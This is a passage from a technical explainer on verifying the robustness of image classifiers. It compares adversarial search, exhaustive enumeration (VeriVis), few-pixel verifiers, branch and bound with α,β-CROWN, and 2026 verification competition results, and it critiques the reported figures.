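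DeepGame did much better as an attack. Wu and colleagues compared six tools on the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes. The table shows the average number of pixels each tool changed to produce a misclassification and the average time it took. CW is an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, L0-TRE is a tool built for the L0 norm, and SafeCV is the program by Wicker and colleagues.

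| Tool | MNIST, pixels changed | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels changed | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

For these runs, DeepGame used a version of A* with a deliberately exaggerated estimate, which finds failures faster but gives up the lower limit.

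The nearest failure a search finds may not be the nearest there is, as the table shows. On MNIST, DLV changed more than twice as many pixels as DeepGame, so someone who had only DLV's results would have thought the network about twice as robust as it was. (The averages may cover slightly different pictures, since they include only successful attacks.) DeepGame's results were not the best possible either, because L0-TRE needed fewer pixels on CIFAR-10. To prove by enumeration that a six-pixel failure on an MNIST digit is the nearest, we would have to rule out every change to five pixels. Checking all 2.6 × 10^24 of those changes would take 83 billion years at a million a second.

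Even without a lower limit, an upper limit can be small enough to show that a network is fragile. Wu and colleagues tested the winning network from the company Nexar's competition to classify traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. The pictures had 37,632 dimensions, and changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to change the label. In one picture, altering a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. Wu and colleagues then took the 500 pictures in their sample that the network did not already classify as green. DeepGame found changes that made the network classify all of them as green, with an average L0 distance of 3.23.

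### When the search stops without finding anything

If a search stops early without finding an adversarial example, we know only that the pictures it checked keep their label. If we stop after 40 of the 81 two-pixel pictures, for example, the other 41 could all be adversarial. How useful the result is depends on the order in which the search checked the pictures.

If the search works outwards from the original picture, stopping early still leaves a smaller region fully checked. Suppose we check every change to one pixel of an MNIST digit, then every change to two, and stop partway through the changes to three. After 5.5 hours, we have proved that no 8-bit picture within an L0 distance of 2 from the original is adversarial. The unfinished search of three-pixel changes doesn't affect that proof.

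Random sampling supports a different kind of claim. Suppose a share p of the pictures in a region is adversarial and we draw N pictures independently, each equally likely to be any picture in the region. The probability of missing every adversarial example is

(1 − p)^N.

If the share p of misclassified pictures is 3/N, the chance that N random draws find none of them is about 5%. So if we draw N pictures and find no misclassification, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N, meaning that if p were larger, at least 95% of such samples would include a misclassified picture. After a million draws with none found, the limit is three in a million.

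This formula doesn't depend on the size of the region, which makes sampling attractive for images. A million draws give the same limit for 10^374 pictures as for 10^12. But the formula only limits the share of failures and doesn't rule them out. Three in a million of 10^374 is still more than 10^368 pictures. The limit also holds only for the distribution we sampled from, and an attacker doesn't choose pictures at random.

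A guided search that stops without finding a misclassification supports neither kind of claim. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't work outwards in complete layers, so it leaves unchecked pictures at every distance. Each round also depends on the results of earlier ones, so the draws aren't independent and we can't use the number of rounds as N in the formula. Wu and colleagues prove that the search converges once it has explored the full tree, but their proof doesn't apply to a search that stopped after ten rounds.

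Random sampling is also poor at finding failures that accumulate over many pixels. A 784-pixel version of the earlier classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" when the changes add up to +200 levels. Each pixel can rise or fall by at most one level, so the largest possible total is 784. In a random picture from this region, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 23. A total of 200 is almost nine standard deviations away and occurs roughly once in 10^18 draws. A million random draws would almost certainly include no failures, and we would correctly conclude that fewer than three pictures in a million are adversarial. An attack that raised every pixel by one level would still cause a failure on the first try.

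## Which image changes can be checked completely?

A one-level change to every pixel of a digit produces too many pictures to check because each pixel varies independently. Many ordinary changes don't vary pixels independently. Brightening a photograph, for example, adds the same amount to every pixel, so that amount determines the whole result. If it can be any whole level from −100 to 100, there are 201 pictures to check, regardless of how many pixels the photograph has.

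The computation a complete check needs therefore depends on the number of independent choices in a change (its degrees of freedom), not on how many pixels it touches. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool built on this observation. The tool takes a picture and a type of change, generates every picture the change can produce, and runs the classifier on each. Like the game-based search of Wicker and colleagues, it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

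### Why a rotation gives finitely many pictures

Brightness comes in whole levels, while a rotation angle can be any real number. Even so, a picture has only finitely many rotated versions. To rotate it, a program works out where each pixel of the new picture came from in the old one. Pixels have whole-number positions, and this point usually falls between them, so the program takes the value of the nearest pixel. A slightly different angle usually leads to the same nearest pixels and so to exactly the same picture.

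A picture of 3 × 3 pixels is small enough to track through a full turn. If the centre pixel is at (0, 0), the pixel to its right is at (1, 0) and the top right corner is at (1, 1). As the picture turns, every pixel except the centre moves along a circle, and its nearest position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The corners cross such a line at 24.3°, the pixels in the middle of the sides at 30° and 60°, and the corners again at 65.7°. A rotation by 10° therefore returns the original picture, and from 65.7° until the next crossing the picture is the same as after an exact quarter turn. A full turn has 16 of these crossing angles, and the picture stays the same between one and the next.

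Pei and colleagues compute the crossing angles directly. If a pixel starts at (i, j) and crosses a line at (i′, j′), the angle is

c = arccos[(ii′ + jj′) / (√(i² + j²) · √(i′² + j′²))].

(The paper prints ij + i′j′ in the numerator. That would put the 30° crossing at 64°.)

VeriVis calls the resulting angles critical parameter values and defines them by a condition much like minimality. Any angle between two neighbouring critical values must give the same picture as one of them. Huang and colleagues had to assume that the label inside a step matches the label at one of its ends, and whether that holds depends on the network. In VeriVis the pictures themselves match, so any network must give them the same label.

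The crossing angles don't quite meet this condition. Suppose the program rounds halves up. At exactly 30°, only two of the four side pixels have moved, so the picture differs from those just below and just above 30°. The same happens at 60°, and the picture for 45° appears at neither angle. Testing one extra angle inside every gap fixes this and at most doubles the work.

### How many pictures?

During a turn from −2° to 2°, a pixel that lies x columns and y rows from the centre crosses about 0.07 × (x + y) halfway lines. In a 224 × 224 photograph, the 50,176 pixels average 7.8 crossings each. Every four symmetrically placed pixels cross at the same angles, so there should be about 98,000 distinct angles, which is close to the 95,496 that Pei and colleagues give.

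The number grows roughly with the cube of the picture's width, and the paper gives 225,552 for a 299 × 299 photograph, though its introduction attributes the smaller figure to this size. The proof guarantees only that the number grows no faster than the fourth power of the width, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

The table shows the counts for a 224 × 224 photograph and the average time VeriVis took per photograph to check VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, on a laptop with a graphics card.

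| Change | Range | Pictures, at most | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | three kinds | 3 | 1.1 |
| Smoothing by averaging | boxes of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | 1.4 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | 200 | 5 |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels each way | 400 | 8.6 |
| Contrast | multiplied by 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225.3 |
| Covering part of the picture | a fixed mask, anywhere | 33,856 | 238.4 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 714.5 |
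| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 in width and height | 244,036 | 1,798.9 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 in two directions | 250,000 | 1,863.5 |

(A shift of up to 10 pixels both horizontally and vertically has 21 × 21 = 441 cases, so VeriVis seems to have left some out. For a tool that claims to check everything, that matters more than the size of the difference suggests.)

The ranges for the last three changes are narrow, and widening them increases the number of images to check. Combining changes increases it much faster, because VeriVis has to try every setting of one change with every setting of the other. Checking 200 brightness levels for each rotation would take VGG-19 about 40 hours per photograph, and adding contrast would raise that to about 147 years. Complete checking is therefore practical for only one or two parameters at a time, which is too few to describe a foggy road at dusk realistically.

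### What the counts assume about rounding

The rotation count depends on the program copying the nearest pixel. Many programs instead average the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have levels 100 and 150, and the point the program looks up moves gradually from one to the other. Copying gives two possible values, while averaging and rounding to whole levels gives 51.

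The number of rotated pictures is still finite in that case, but it is much larger and depends on the photograph, so the figures in the table no longer apply. If the program passes the averages to the network without rounding, almost any change of angle can produce a new input, so no finite list of inputs is complete.

Pei and colleagues generated their images with OpenCV, an image-processing library whose rotation function averages neighbouring pixels by default. In describing their implementation, they don't say whether they changed this setting. The violations they found are real in either case, but if they kept the default, their runs tested a large sample of rotations and did not verify the whole range.

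Contrast has a similar problem. Pei and colleagues list the gains m/n for whole numbers m and n up to 255, which are the gains at which a pixel's level changes if the program drops fractions. If the program rounds to the nearest level instead, the changes come at (m + ½)/n, and the list can miss some pictures.

Even with the right settings, the proof covers only edits to a stored image file. Tilting the camera by 1° produces a new photograph whose pixels aren't copies of the old ones.

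### What VeriVis found in 2017

In VeriVis, a violation is an altered picture whose top label differs from the one the network gave the original. In tests on ten photographs per type of change, rotations of up to 2° produced an average of 25,308 violations per photograph in VGG-19, about a quarter of the rotations to check. The average was 45,643, or about a fifth, in Inception-v3, which takes 299 × 299 pictures. These networks date from 2014 and 2015, so the figures are weak evidence about the classifiers people use now.

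Successful verifications were rarer, and Pei and colleagues report them only for cheap checks. They ran the small classifier MobileNet on all 100,000 test photographs of an ImageNet competition, with four kinds of change that each produce at most four pictures:

- median smoothing, which left the label unchanged for 28.5% of the photographs
- dilation, which spreads bright areas, for 31%
- reflection, for 32.8%
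- erosion, which spreads dark areas, for 34.6%

MobileNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 70.7%. The paper summarises these results as verifying 31.7% of images on average, but that figure excludes rotations, which a reader could easily miss. The reflection test also requires a classifier to recognise everything upside down, which may not be a reasonable requirement.

They also compared VeriVis with a gradient-based search on brightness changes, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations. This ratio overstates VeriVis's advantage, because one violation is enough to show that a region is unsafe. But with only 200 pictures to check, there is little reason to use a search that can miss violations.

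Since VeriVis needs only a classifier's answers, Pei and colleagues could also test five commercial image-recognition services. Google's service changed its answer for an average of 82 of the 200 brightness levels. The researchers left out rotations because queries were slow and cost a tenth of a cent each. Testing the rotations of one photograph on Google's service would have cost about $95 and taken a day.

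### A few pixels, anywhere in the picture

A change to three pixels also has few degrees of freedom, three positions and three levels, but the positions alone give 80 million choices in an MNIST digit. For four pixels, trying every level at every position would take millions of years. A team at the Technion in Israel has cut this to minutes by enumerating only the positions, in large groups, and using another kind of verifier to check the levels.

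A bound-based verifier can sometimes prove that a digit's label never changes when 50 chosen pixels take any values and the rest stay fixed. It calculates limits on the network's scores that hold for every such picture, without running the network on individual pictures. One proof covers all 230,300 ways to choose four pixels from the 50, including values between the grey levels. The verifier can then repeat this for other groups of pixels. If every possible choice of four pixels lies within at least one group, and the verifier proves that the label is fixed for each group, then no four-pixel change anywhere in the picture can alter the label.

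Mathematicians call such a collection of groups a covering design. The best-known small example has seven points, which we can treat as a picture with seven pixels. There are 21 pairs of pixels, but seven groups of three cover them all:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Seven proofs therefore replace 21.

Each proof covers more changes than we need, because it lets every pixel in the group change together. Larger groups require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. A failed proof doesn't tell us whether the region is unsafe, so the verifier divides the group into smaller ones that cover the same choices and tries again. If it can't prove a group of exactly four pixels safe, it passes the group to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example. The method is therefore sound and complete if the solver is.

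Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented the first of the group's tools, Calzone, at the programming conference SPLASH in 2023. Calzone tries sample groups of different sizes, measures how often the proofs succeed and how long they take, and uses the results to choose the sizes that should take the least total time.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced its successor, CoVerD, which also allows groups of unequal size. If we delete pixel 7 from the example, four groups of three and three groups of two still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD predicts the group sizes of several candidate coverings, estimates from them how long each covering would take, and uses these estimates to choose one.

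### Faster few-pixel verifiers

If an attacker can change only four pixels, it is wasteful to let all 50 in a group change together. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, put the limit on the number of changes into the calculation of the bounds. In their example, a network has three inputs between −1 and 1, and the first unit computes

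2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃.

At the original input, (−0.3, 0, 0.65), the result is 3.95. Changing the inputs one at a time can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the lower limit is 3.95 − 15.95 = −12. If only two may change, we subtract only the two largest reductions and get −10.6. This small difference carries through the later layers. The final lower limits on the network's output are −1 and 0.05, so only the second method proves that the output is never negative.

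The groups are still needed even with tighter bounds. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied their bounds to whole pictures in which one pixel could change. On one MNIST network, they proved 94 of the 97 robust cases. On the largest MNIST network they proved none of 94, and they proved none on the networks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). Within CoVerD, the same bounds allowed larger groups to pass and made the tool 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest cases.

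In Calzone and CoVerD, every changed pixel has to lie inside the group. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) only requires a certain number of them to lie inside and lets the others be anywhere. For a limit of five changed pixels, one group might be "this pixel and any four others". An MNIST digit has 784 such groups, one for each pixel, and if all of them pass, 784 proofs cover all 2.4 × 10¹² choices of five pixels. When a group fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel and tries again. It can also start with Calzone's kind of group, and it tests samples to decide which approach will probably be faster for a given image.

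Deng and colleagues compared the tools on 740 cases in which five pixels could change. They used 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and limited each case to half an hour.

| Tool | Cases proved, of 740 |
|---|---|
| CoVerD | 100 |
| CoVerD with the bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen | 375 |
| FocusBranch | 641 |

Changes to four pixels are easier to check, although there are still 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels from an MNIST image. On a server with four graphics processors, CoVerD with the new bounds proved 67 of 72 such cases for an MNIST network with 512 units, in an average of 166 seconds. FocusBranch proved 70, in an average of 10 seconds.

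Some of FocusBranch's advantage comes from analysing many groups at once on the graphics processors, which the other two can't do. The problem still gets harder quickly as the number of pixels grows. Across all the networks tested at each limit, FocusBranch proved 99.8% of cases with three pixels, 98.8% with four, 86.6% with five and 57% with six.

These percentages exclude every picture for which an attack had already found an adversarial example. They measure how often the tool succeeds when a proof may exist, not how robust the networks are. In the CIFAR-10 test, for example, the network classified nine of ten photographs correctly, but four of those nine had known adversarial examples within three pixels. FocusBranch proved the network robust on four of the remaining five, which is 80% of the cases it attempted but fewer than half of the correctly classified photographs.

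Deng and colleagues also tried only a three-pixel limit for CIFAR-10 and for their largest network, which has 34,688 units. Even at this limit, the bounds were so loose that the tool relied heavily on the exact solver. VeriVis can handle much larger networks because it only has to run them, while a few-pixel verifier has to analyse every layer.

### Rounding the inputs instead

VeriVis relies on rounding that image programs do anyway. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds rounding to make a network easy to check. The networks it checks output turning advice to help an aircraft avoid a collision. Each has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. Engineers train such networks to imitate a table of precomputed advice that is too large to store on the aircraft.

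Jia and Rinard put a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value in the table. With 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each speed, the network can only ever receive

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

different inputs. Evaluating all of them took 0.384 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 50 units, and 0.866 seconds for one with seven layers of 100. After that, anyone can check any number of safety rules against the stored answers. Since the check runs the network itself, it also avoids the arithmetic errors that can mislead a solver.

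For one rule about a nearby aircraft, only 60 of the inputs mattered, and checking them took 0.002 seconds on either network. ReluVal, a verifier for real-valued inputs, took 0.622 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger. The two methods don't prove quite the same thing, because ReluVal analysed the network without the rounding layer. The paper is also inconsistent about which advice the rule requires, giving "strong left" in one place and "weak right" in another, so the timing is more informative than the result.

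(The 60 inputs are those that lie inside the rule's limits, but some permitted inputs round to a value outside them. The rule allows directions down to −0.4 radians, and the nearest value in the table to −0.4 is −0.471. Including that direction raises the number to 90, which hardly affects the time.)

The larger network recommended the same action as the table for 98.54% of the table's entries. This figure doesn't measure how rounding affects accuracy, because rounding doesn't change those entries. For inputs between them, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest entry gave effective advice. They recommend the method only where the rounded network is accurate enough and has few enough inputs to enumerate.

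### Could an image classifier round as coarsely?

An image classifier has too many possible inputs to check them all. Twenty pixels that can only be black or white already have 1,048,576 combinations, more than all the inputs of the collision-avoidance network. Rounding all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to black or white still leaves about 10²³⁶ possible images.

Checking the region around one picture is more promising, because coarse rounding removes most small changes. For example, if the region is an L∞ ball with a radius of four levels, and levels of 127 and below are rounded to black and the rest to white, a pixel can change colour only if its original level is between 124 and 131. If levels were spread evenly from 0 to 255, that would be one pixel in 32, which is 24 or 25 pixels per digit. The region would shrink from about 10⁷⁴⁸ pictures to about 24 million, which would take 24 seconds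 to check at a million pictures a second. The number should be even smaller for real MNIST digits, because most of their pixels are close to black or white.

The same calculation for a CIFAR-10 photograph leaves 96 values that can change and 8 × 10²⁸ pictures, which is still far too many to check. The rounding would also reduce the photograph to eight colours. Handwritten digits remain readable in black and white, so a digit classifier trained on rounded pictures might lose little accuracy. I expect a photograph classifier would lose much more, but Jia and Rinard's experiments don't involve images, so they don't show how much.

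Rounding also magnifies the changes it doesn't remove. A pixel that moves from level 127 to 128 reaches the network as a jump from black to white, so an attacker who may only adjust pixels slightly can completely flip any near the threshold. Finer rounding makes these jumps smaller but lets more pixels change, because 16 grey levels have 15 thresholds, while two levels have only one. If the original levels are again spread evenly, about 47% of a digit's pixels could change with 16 levels, and the region would contain about 10¹¹¹ pictures.

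## How do other verifiers cover a region without enumerating it?

Even after coarse rounding, the region around one digit can contain about 10¹¹¹ pictures, so most verifiers analyse whole sets of inputs instead of checking pictures one at a time. They do this either by calculating limits on the network's scores or by describing the network to a solver in equations and inequalities. The two approaches have largely merged, and the strongest current tools use both.

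### Limits on the output

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and two ReLU units, and its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂).

Suppose the inputs are two grey pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, the output f is the score for "dog", and the score for "cat" is always 5.2. The network labels an all-black picture "cat", since f(0, 0) is 0. If each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, the region is safe as long as f stays below 5.2.

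Interval propagation computes the lowest and highest value each unit could have, one layer at a time. The first sum, 2x₁ − 3x₂, is lowest when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and highest when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The first column of the table shows the calculation for the whole region.

| | Whole region | x₂ from 0 to 0.5 | x₂ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sum | −3 to 2 | −1.5 to 2 | −3 to 0.5 |
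| First sum after ReLU | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Second sum, before and after ReLU | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Output | 0 to 7 | 0 to 5 | 2 to 5.5 |

The upper limit of 7 is above 5.2, so this calculation doesn't settle the question. No picture reaches 7, because the first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ is 0 and the second reaches 5 only when x₂ is 1. The true maximum is 5, at (1, 1).

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a more refined bound-based method as sound but incomplete. Intervals are also sound but incomplete, because the limit can be too high even when the region is safe.

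### One split

Splitting the region makes the limits tighter. The last two columns of the table show dark and light values of x₂ separately. The upper limit falls from 7 to 5 in the first half, which proves that half safe, and to 5.5 in the second. Splitting the second half again at 0.75 gives limits of 4.5 and 5, so three boxes are enough to complete the proof for all 65,536 whole-level pictures and everything between them.

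This procedure, called branch and bound, discards each part of the region that it can prove safe and splits the others until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

Splitting pixels works less well on real images, because halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST digit just once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers for larger networks usually split on ReLU units instead. In the example, the second sum is never negative, so only the first unit can be either on or off:

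- If it is on, the output is 3x₁ + x₂, which is at most 4.
- If it is off, the output is x₁ + 4x₂, which is at most 5.

Both limits are below 5.2, so one split is enough. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a linear solver can settle that case exactly. A search that splits on units is therefore complete, given enough time, but it may have to examine 2ⁿ cases if n units are undecided.

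### Better limits, fewer splits

The tool α,β-CROWN reduces the number of cases by calculating tighter limits before it splits. Ladner and colleagues list its main parts, and the small network is enough to illustrate them.

Intervals forget how each unit depends on the pixels. CROWN, the oldest part of the tool, keeps that information by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Call the first sum u. It runs from −3 to 2, and over that range max(0, u) never rises above the line 0.4u + 1.2. Substituting the line gives

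f ≤ 0.4(2x₁ − 3x₂) + 1.2 + x₁ + 4x₂ = 1.8x₁ + 2.8x₂ + 1.2,

which is at most 5.8. That is already much better than 7, without any split.

The lower line can be any αu with α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay on or below the ReLU. The best α depends on the rest of the network, so the tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent until the limits stop improving.

β brings in what a split has established. If the first unit is on, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ can't be negative. The limit of 4 ignored this, because it came from the picture (1, 1), where the unit is off. For any β ≥ 0, adding β(2x₁ − 3x₂) can't lower the expression anywhere in this case, so

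f ≤ (3 + 2β)x₁ + (1 − 3β)x₂.

With β = ⅓, the x₂ term vanishes and the limit drops to 3.67, the true maximum for this case. In a network with thousands of units, tighter limits let the tool discard many cases without splitting them further. The calculations also suit graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which f is at least 5.2. If the solver proves that there isn't one, the region is safe.

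In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues describe two kinds of solver. An SMT solver handles the logical choices separately from the arithmetic. One part proposes a combination of choices, such as "the first unit is on", and another checks whether the resulting inequalities can all hold. If they can't, the second part returns an explanation of the conflict, which the solver adds to its rules. One conflict can eliminate many combinations that the solver hasn't tried.

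Reluplex adapts this approach to ReLU networks. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if the repairs keep failing. This allowed it to leave many units of the aircraft networks unsplit.

A mixed-integer solver finds the largest value of an expression when some variables must be whole numbers. For the first unit, we can introduce a variable z that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The unit's output y must then satisfy

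y ≥ 0, y ≥ u, y ≤ 2z and y ≤ u + 3(1 − z).

Setting z to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal u. The solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. The largest output is then 5.8, at (1, 1) with z = 0.4. Since a unit must be either on or off, the solver then tries z = 0 and z = 1 separately, and finds maxima of 5 and 3.67.

The relaxed problem gives 5.8, as CROWN's line did, because allowing fractional values of z amounts to allowing every y up to that line. The methods differ mainly in how accurately they solve each relaxed problem and how many they can solve per second. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. NeuralSAT, another competition tool, combines the conflict learning of an SMT solver with calculated limits.

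### What can these tools prove now?

Early solvers handled very small networks. In their survey, Leofante and colleagues count a network of 1,341 nodes among the larger ones verified by then. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks used to test Reluplex show the progress since then most clearly. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case.

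α,β-CROWN won that competition, as it had the year before according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was close behind. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on six sets of image-classification cases. Each case consists of one picture and one region. A case is refuted if the tool found a counterexample.

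| Pictures and network | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |
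| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, six networks trained for verification | not listed | 6 minutes on average | 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Traffic signs, three binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The transformer regions are L∞ balls with a radius of one grey level. The six networks in the fifth row have radii of one, two or eight levels, and the traffic-sign cases have radii from 1 to 15. Ladner and colleagues don't list the radii for the other three sets, which makes the VGG16 result hard to judge, because a proof for a very small radius establishes little about robustness. The 18 VGG16 regions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Every proof applies to input images, whereas DLV searched VGG16's hidden units.

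The percentages also depend on which cases the proposers of each set chose. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets, and left out pictures that the basic CROWN method could verify. For the transformers, they also left out pictures with known adversarial examples. The remaining cases are harder than average, so verifying 123 of 200 doesn't mean that 61.5% of ordinary pictures are verifiable.

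This selection also makes one surprising result difficult to check. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer cases safe, while the next best tool proved 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound tools, because nobody has a counterexample that would reveal a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers in total on two other sets, so its perfect score here needs independent confirmation.

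SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, helps show how much branch and bound contributes. It runs one attack and then computes bounds with α-CROWN, but never splits the problem. It proved 120 of 150 malware-classification cases, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. It proved none on CIFAR-100, although the selection had removed the cases that suit it best. It also proved none of the 60 cases for networks trained for verification, while α,β-CROWN proved 27.

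### Results on unselected pictures

The researchers who created those 60 cases also ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. These figures are more useful because nobody had removed the easy or hopeless pictures.

| Pictures and L∞ radius | Network | Correctly classified | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
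| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a radius of two levels, a CIFAR-10 region can contain up to 5³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10²¹⁴⁷, which is too many to enumerate. The tool settled more than 85% of such regions for both networks, within 1,000 seconds per region.

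These networks, however, were trained to be easier to verify. Interval limits are quick to compute, and a training program can calculate how they change with each weight, then adjust the weights to tighten them. Kohli and colleagues explain that this produces networks that are easier to verify. It also makes them less accurate. At a radius of eight levels, the CIFAR-10 classifier gets only 57% of unaltered pictures right, which would make it a poor choice for most purposes.

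The timeouts can change which network appears more robust. At two levels, the verifier proved 66.04% of cases safe for the standard network and 60.28% for the wide one. If every timed-out case were also safe, the wide network would lead by 74.61% to 72.62%. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks used about 35 days of computing time.

### A failure between two pictures

These verifiers normally treat a region as a continuous box. Image files contain only whole grey levels, but a proof for the box covers every 8-bit picture inside it, without a Lipschitz constant or any assumption about minimal manipulations. As with a grid, the box has to contain whatever the program's resizing and normalising can produce.

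A counterexample is different, because it may lie between grey levels. Take a network with two ReLU units that scores "dog" minus "cat" as

0.4 − max(0, p − q + 50.5) − max(0, q − p − 50.5),

where p and q are the grey levels of two pixels. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between p − q and −50.5. For whole levels this distance is at least 0.5, so "cat" always wins by at least 0.1. But a verifier working with real numbers can return (99.75, 150.25), where "dog" wins by 0.4. Rounding that input to whole levels gives (100, 150), which the network labels "cat".

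In this example, all 81 whole-level pictures within four levels of (100, 150) are safe, but the verifier correctly reports that the continuous region is unsafe. An exhaustive search would need 81 runs to settle the question for 8-bit pictures.

How often this happens with trained classifiers matters to anyone who uses these tools on image files, but the competition results don't show it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly within the stated region, but they don't require its pixel values to be whole grey levels. The refuted cases in the tables may therefore include regions where no picture with whole grey levels is misclassified.

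Some counterexamples are certain to survive rounding. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, or 0.5/255. With the invented Lipschitz sum of 100 used earlier for L∞, this changes the gap between two scores by at most 0.2, so a picture stays misclassified if the wrong class leads by more than that. If the region's edges fall on whole levels, as they do for radii of one, two or eight levels, the rounded picture also stays inside the region. In that case, if the network's score difference is a plain weighted sum, the worst point of the box is a corner, which is already an 8-bit picture. Rounding is most likely to remove counterexamples when the region is tiny. An L∞ ball with a radius of 0.4 levels contains only one 8-bit picture, the original, so every counterexample in it disappears on rounding.

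The precaution that takes the least computation is to round each counterexample and run the network again. If the network still misclassifies the rounded picture and the picture is still in the region, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the verifier can split the box between the two nearest whole levels. For a pixel value of 99.75, it would continue with levels up to 99 and levels from 100 upwards, and ignore the values between them. Mixed-integer solvers already treat fractional values this way, so one can declare the pixels to be whole-number variables and get an exact answer for 8-bit pictures. In the worst case, the boxes shrink until each contains one picture, and the method becomes an exhaustive search.

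A verifier that accepts only real-valued inputs can also handle discrete ones if we add units that detect fractions. For an input x between 0 and 1,

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The competition's SAT ReLU cases use this idea, with two extra units per input and a second output that must not be positive. They encode logic problems with up to 100 true-or-false variables, which gives up to 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible inputs. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 cases, half of which required a proof that no solution exists.

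Those results show that a solver can settle a large discrete problem without enumerating it, but they come from randomly generated formulas in networks with one hidden layer. Photographs need more detecting units. Extending the same construction to a radius of r levels takes 4r units per pixel, or 3,136 for an MNIST digit at a radius of one level, and the verifier may have to split on any of them.

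### Networks that compute with integers

Phones and other small devices often run quantised networks, which store weights and activations as short whole numbers or fractions with few digits. Quantisation changes what the network computes, so a proof for the original may not hold for the quantised network.

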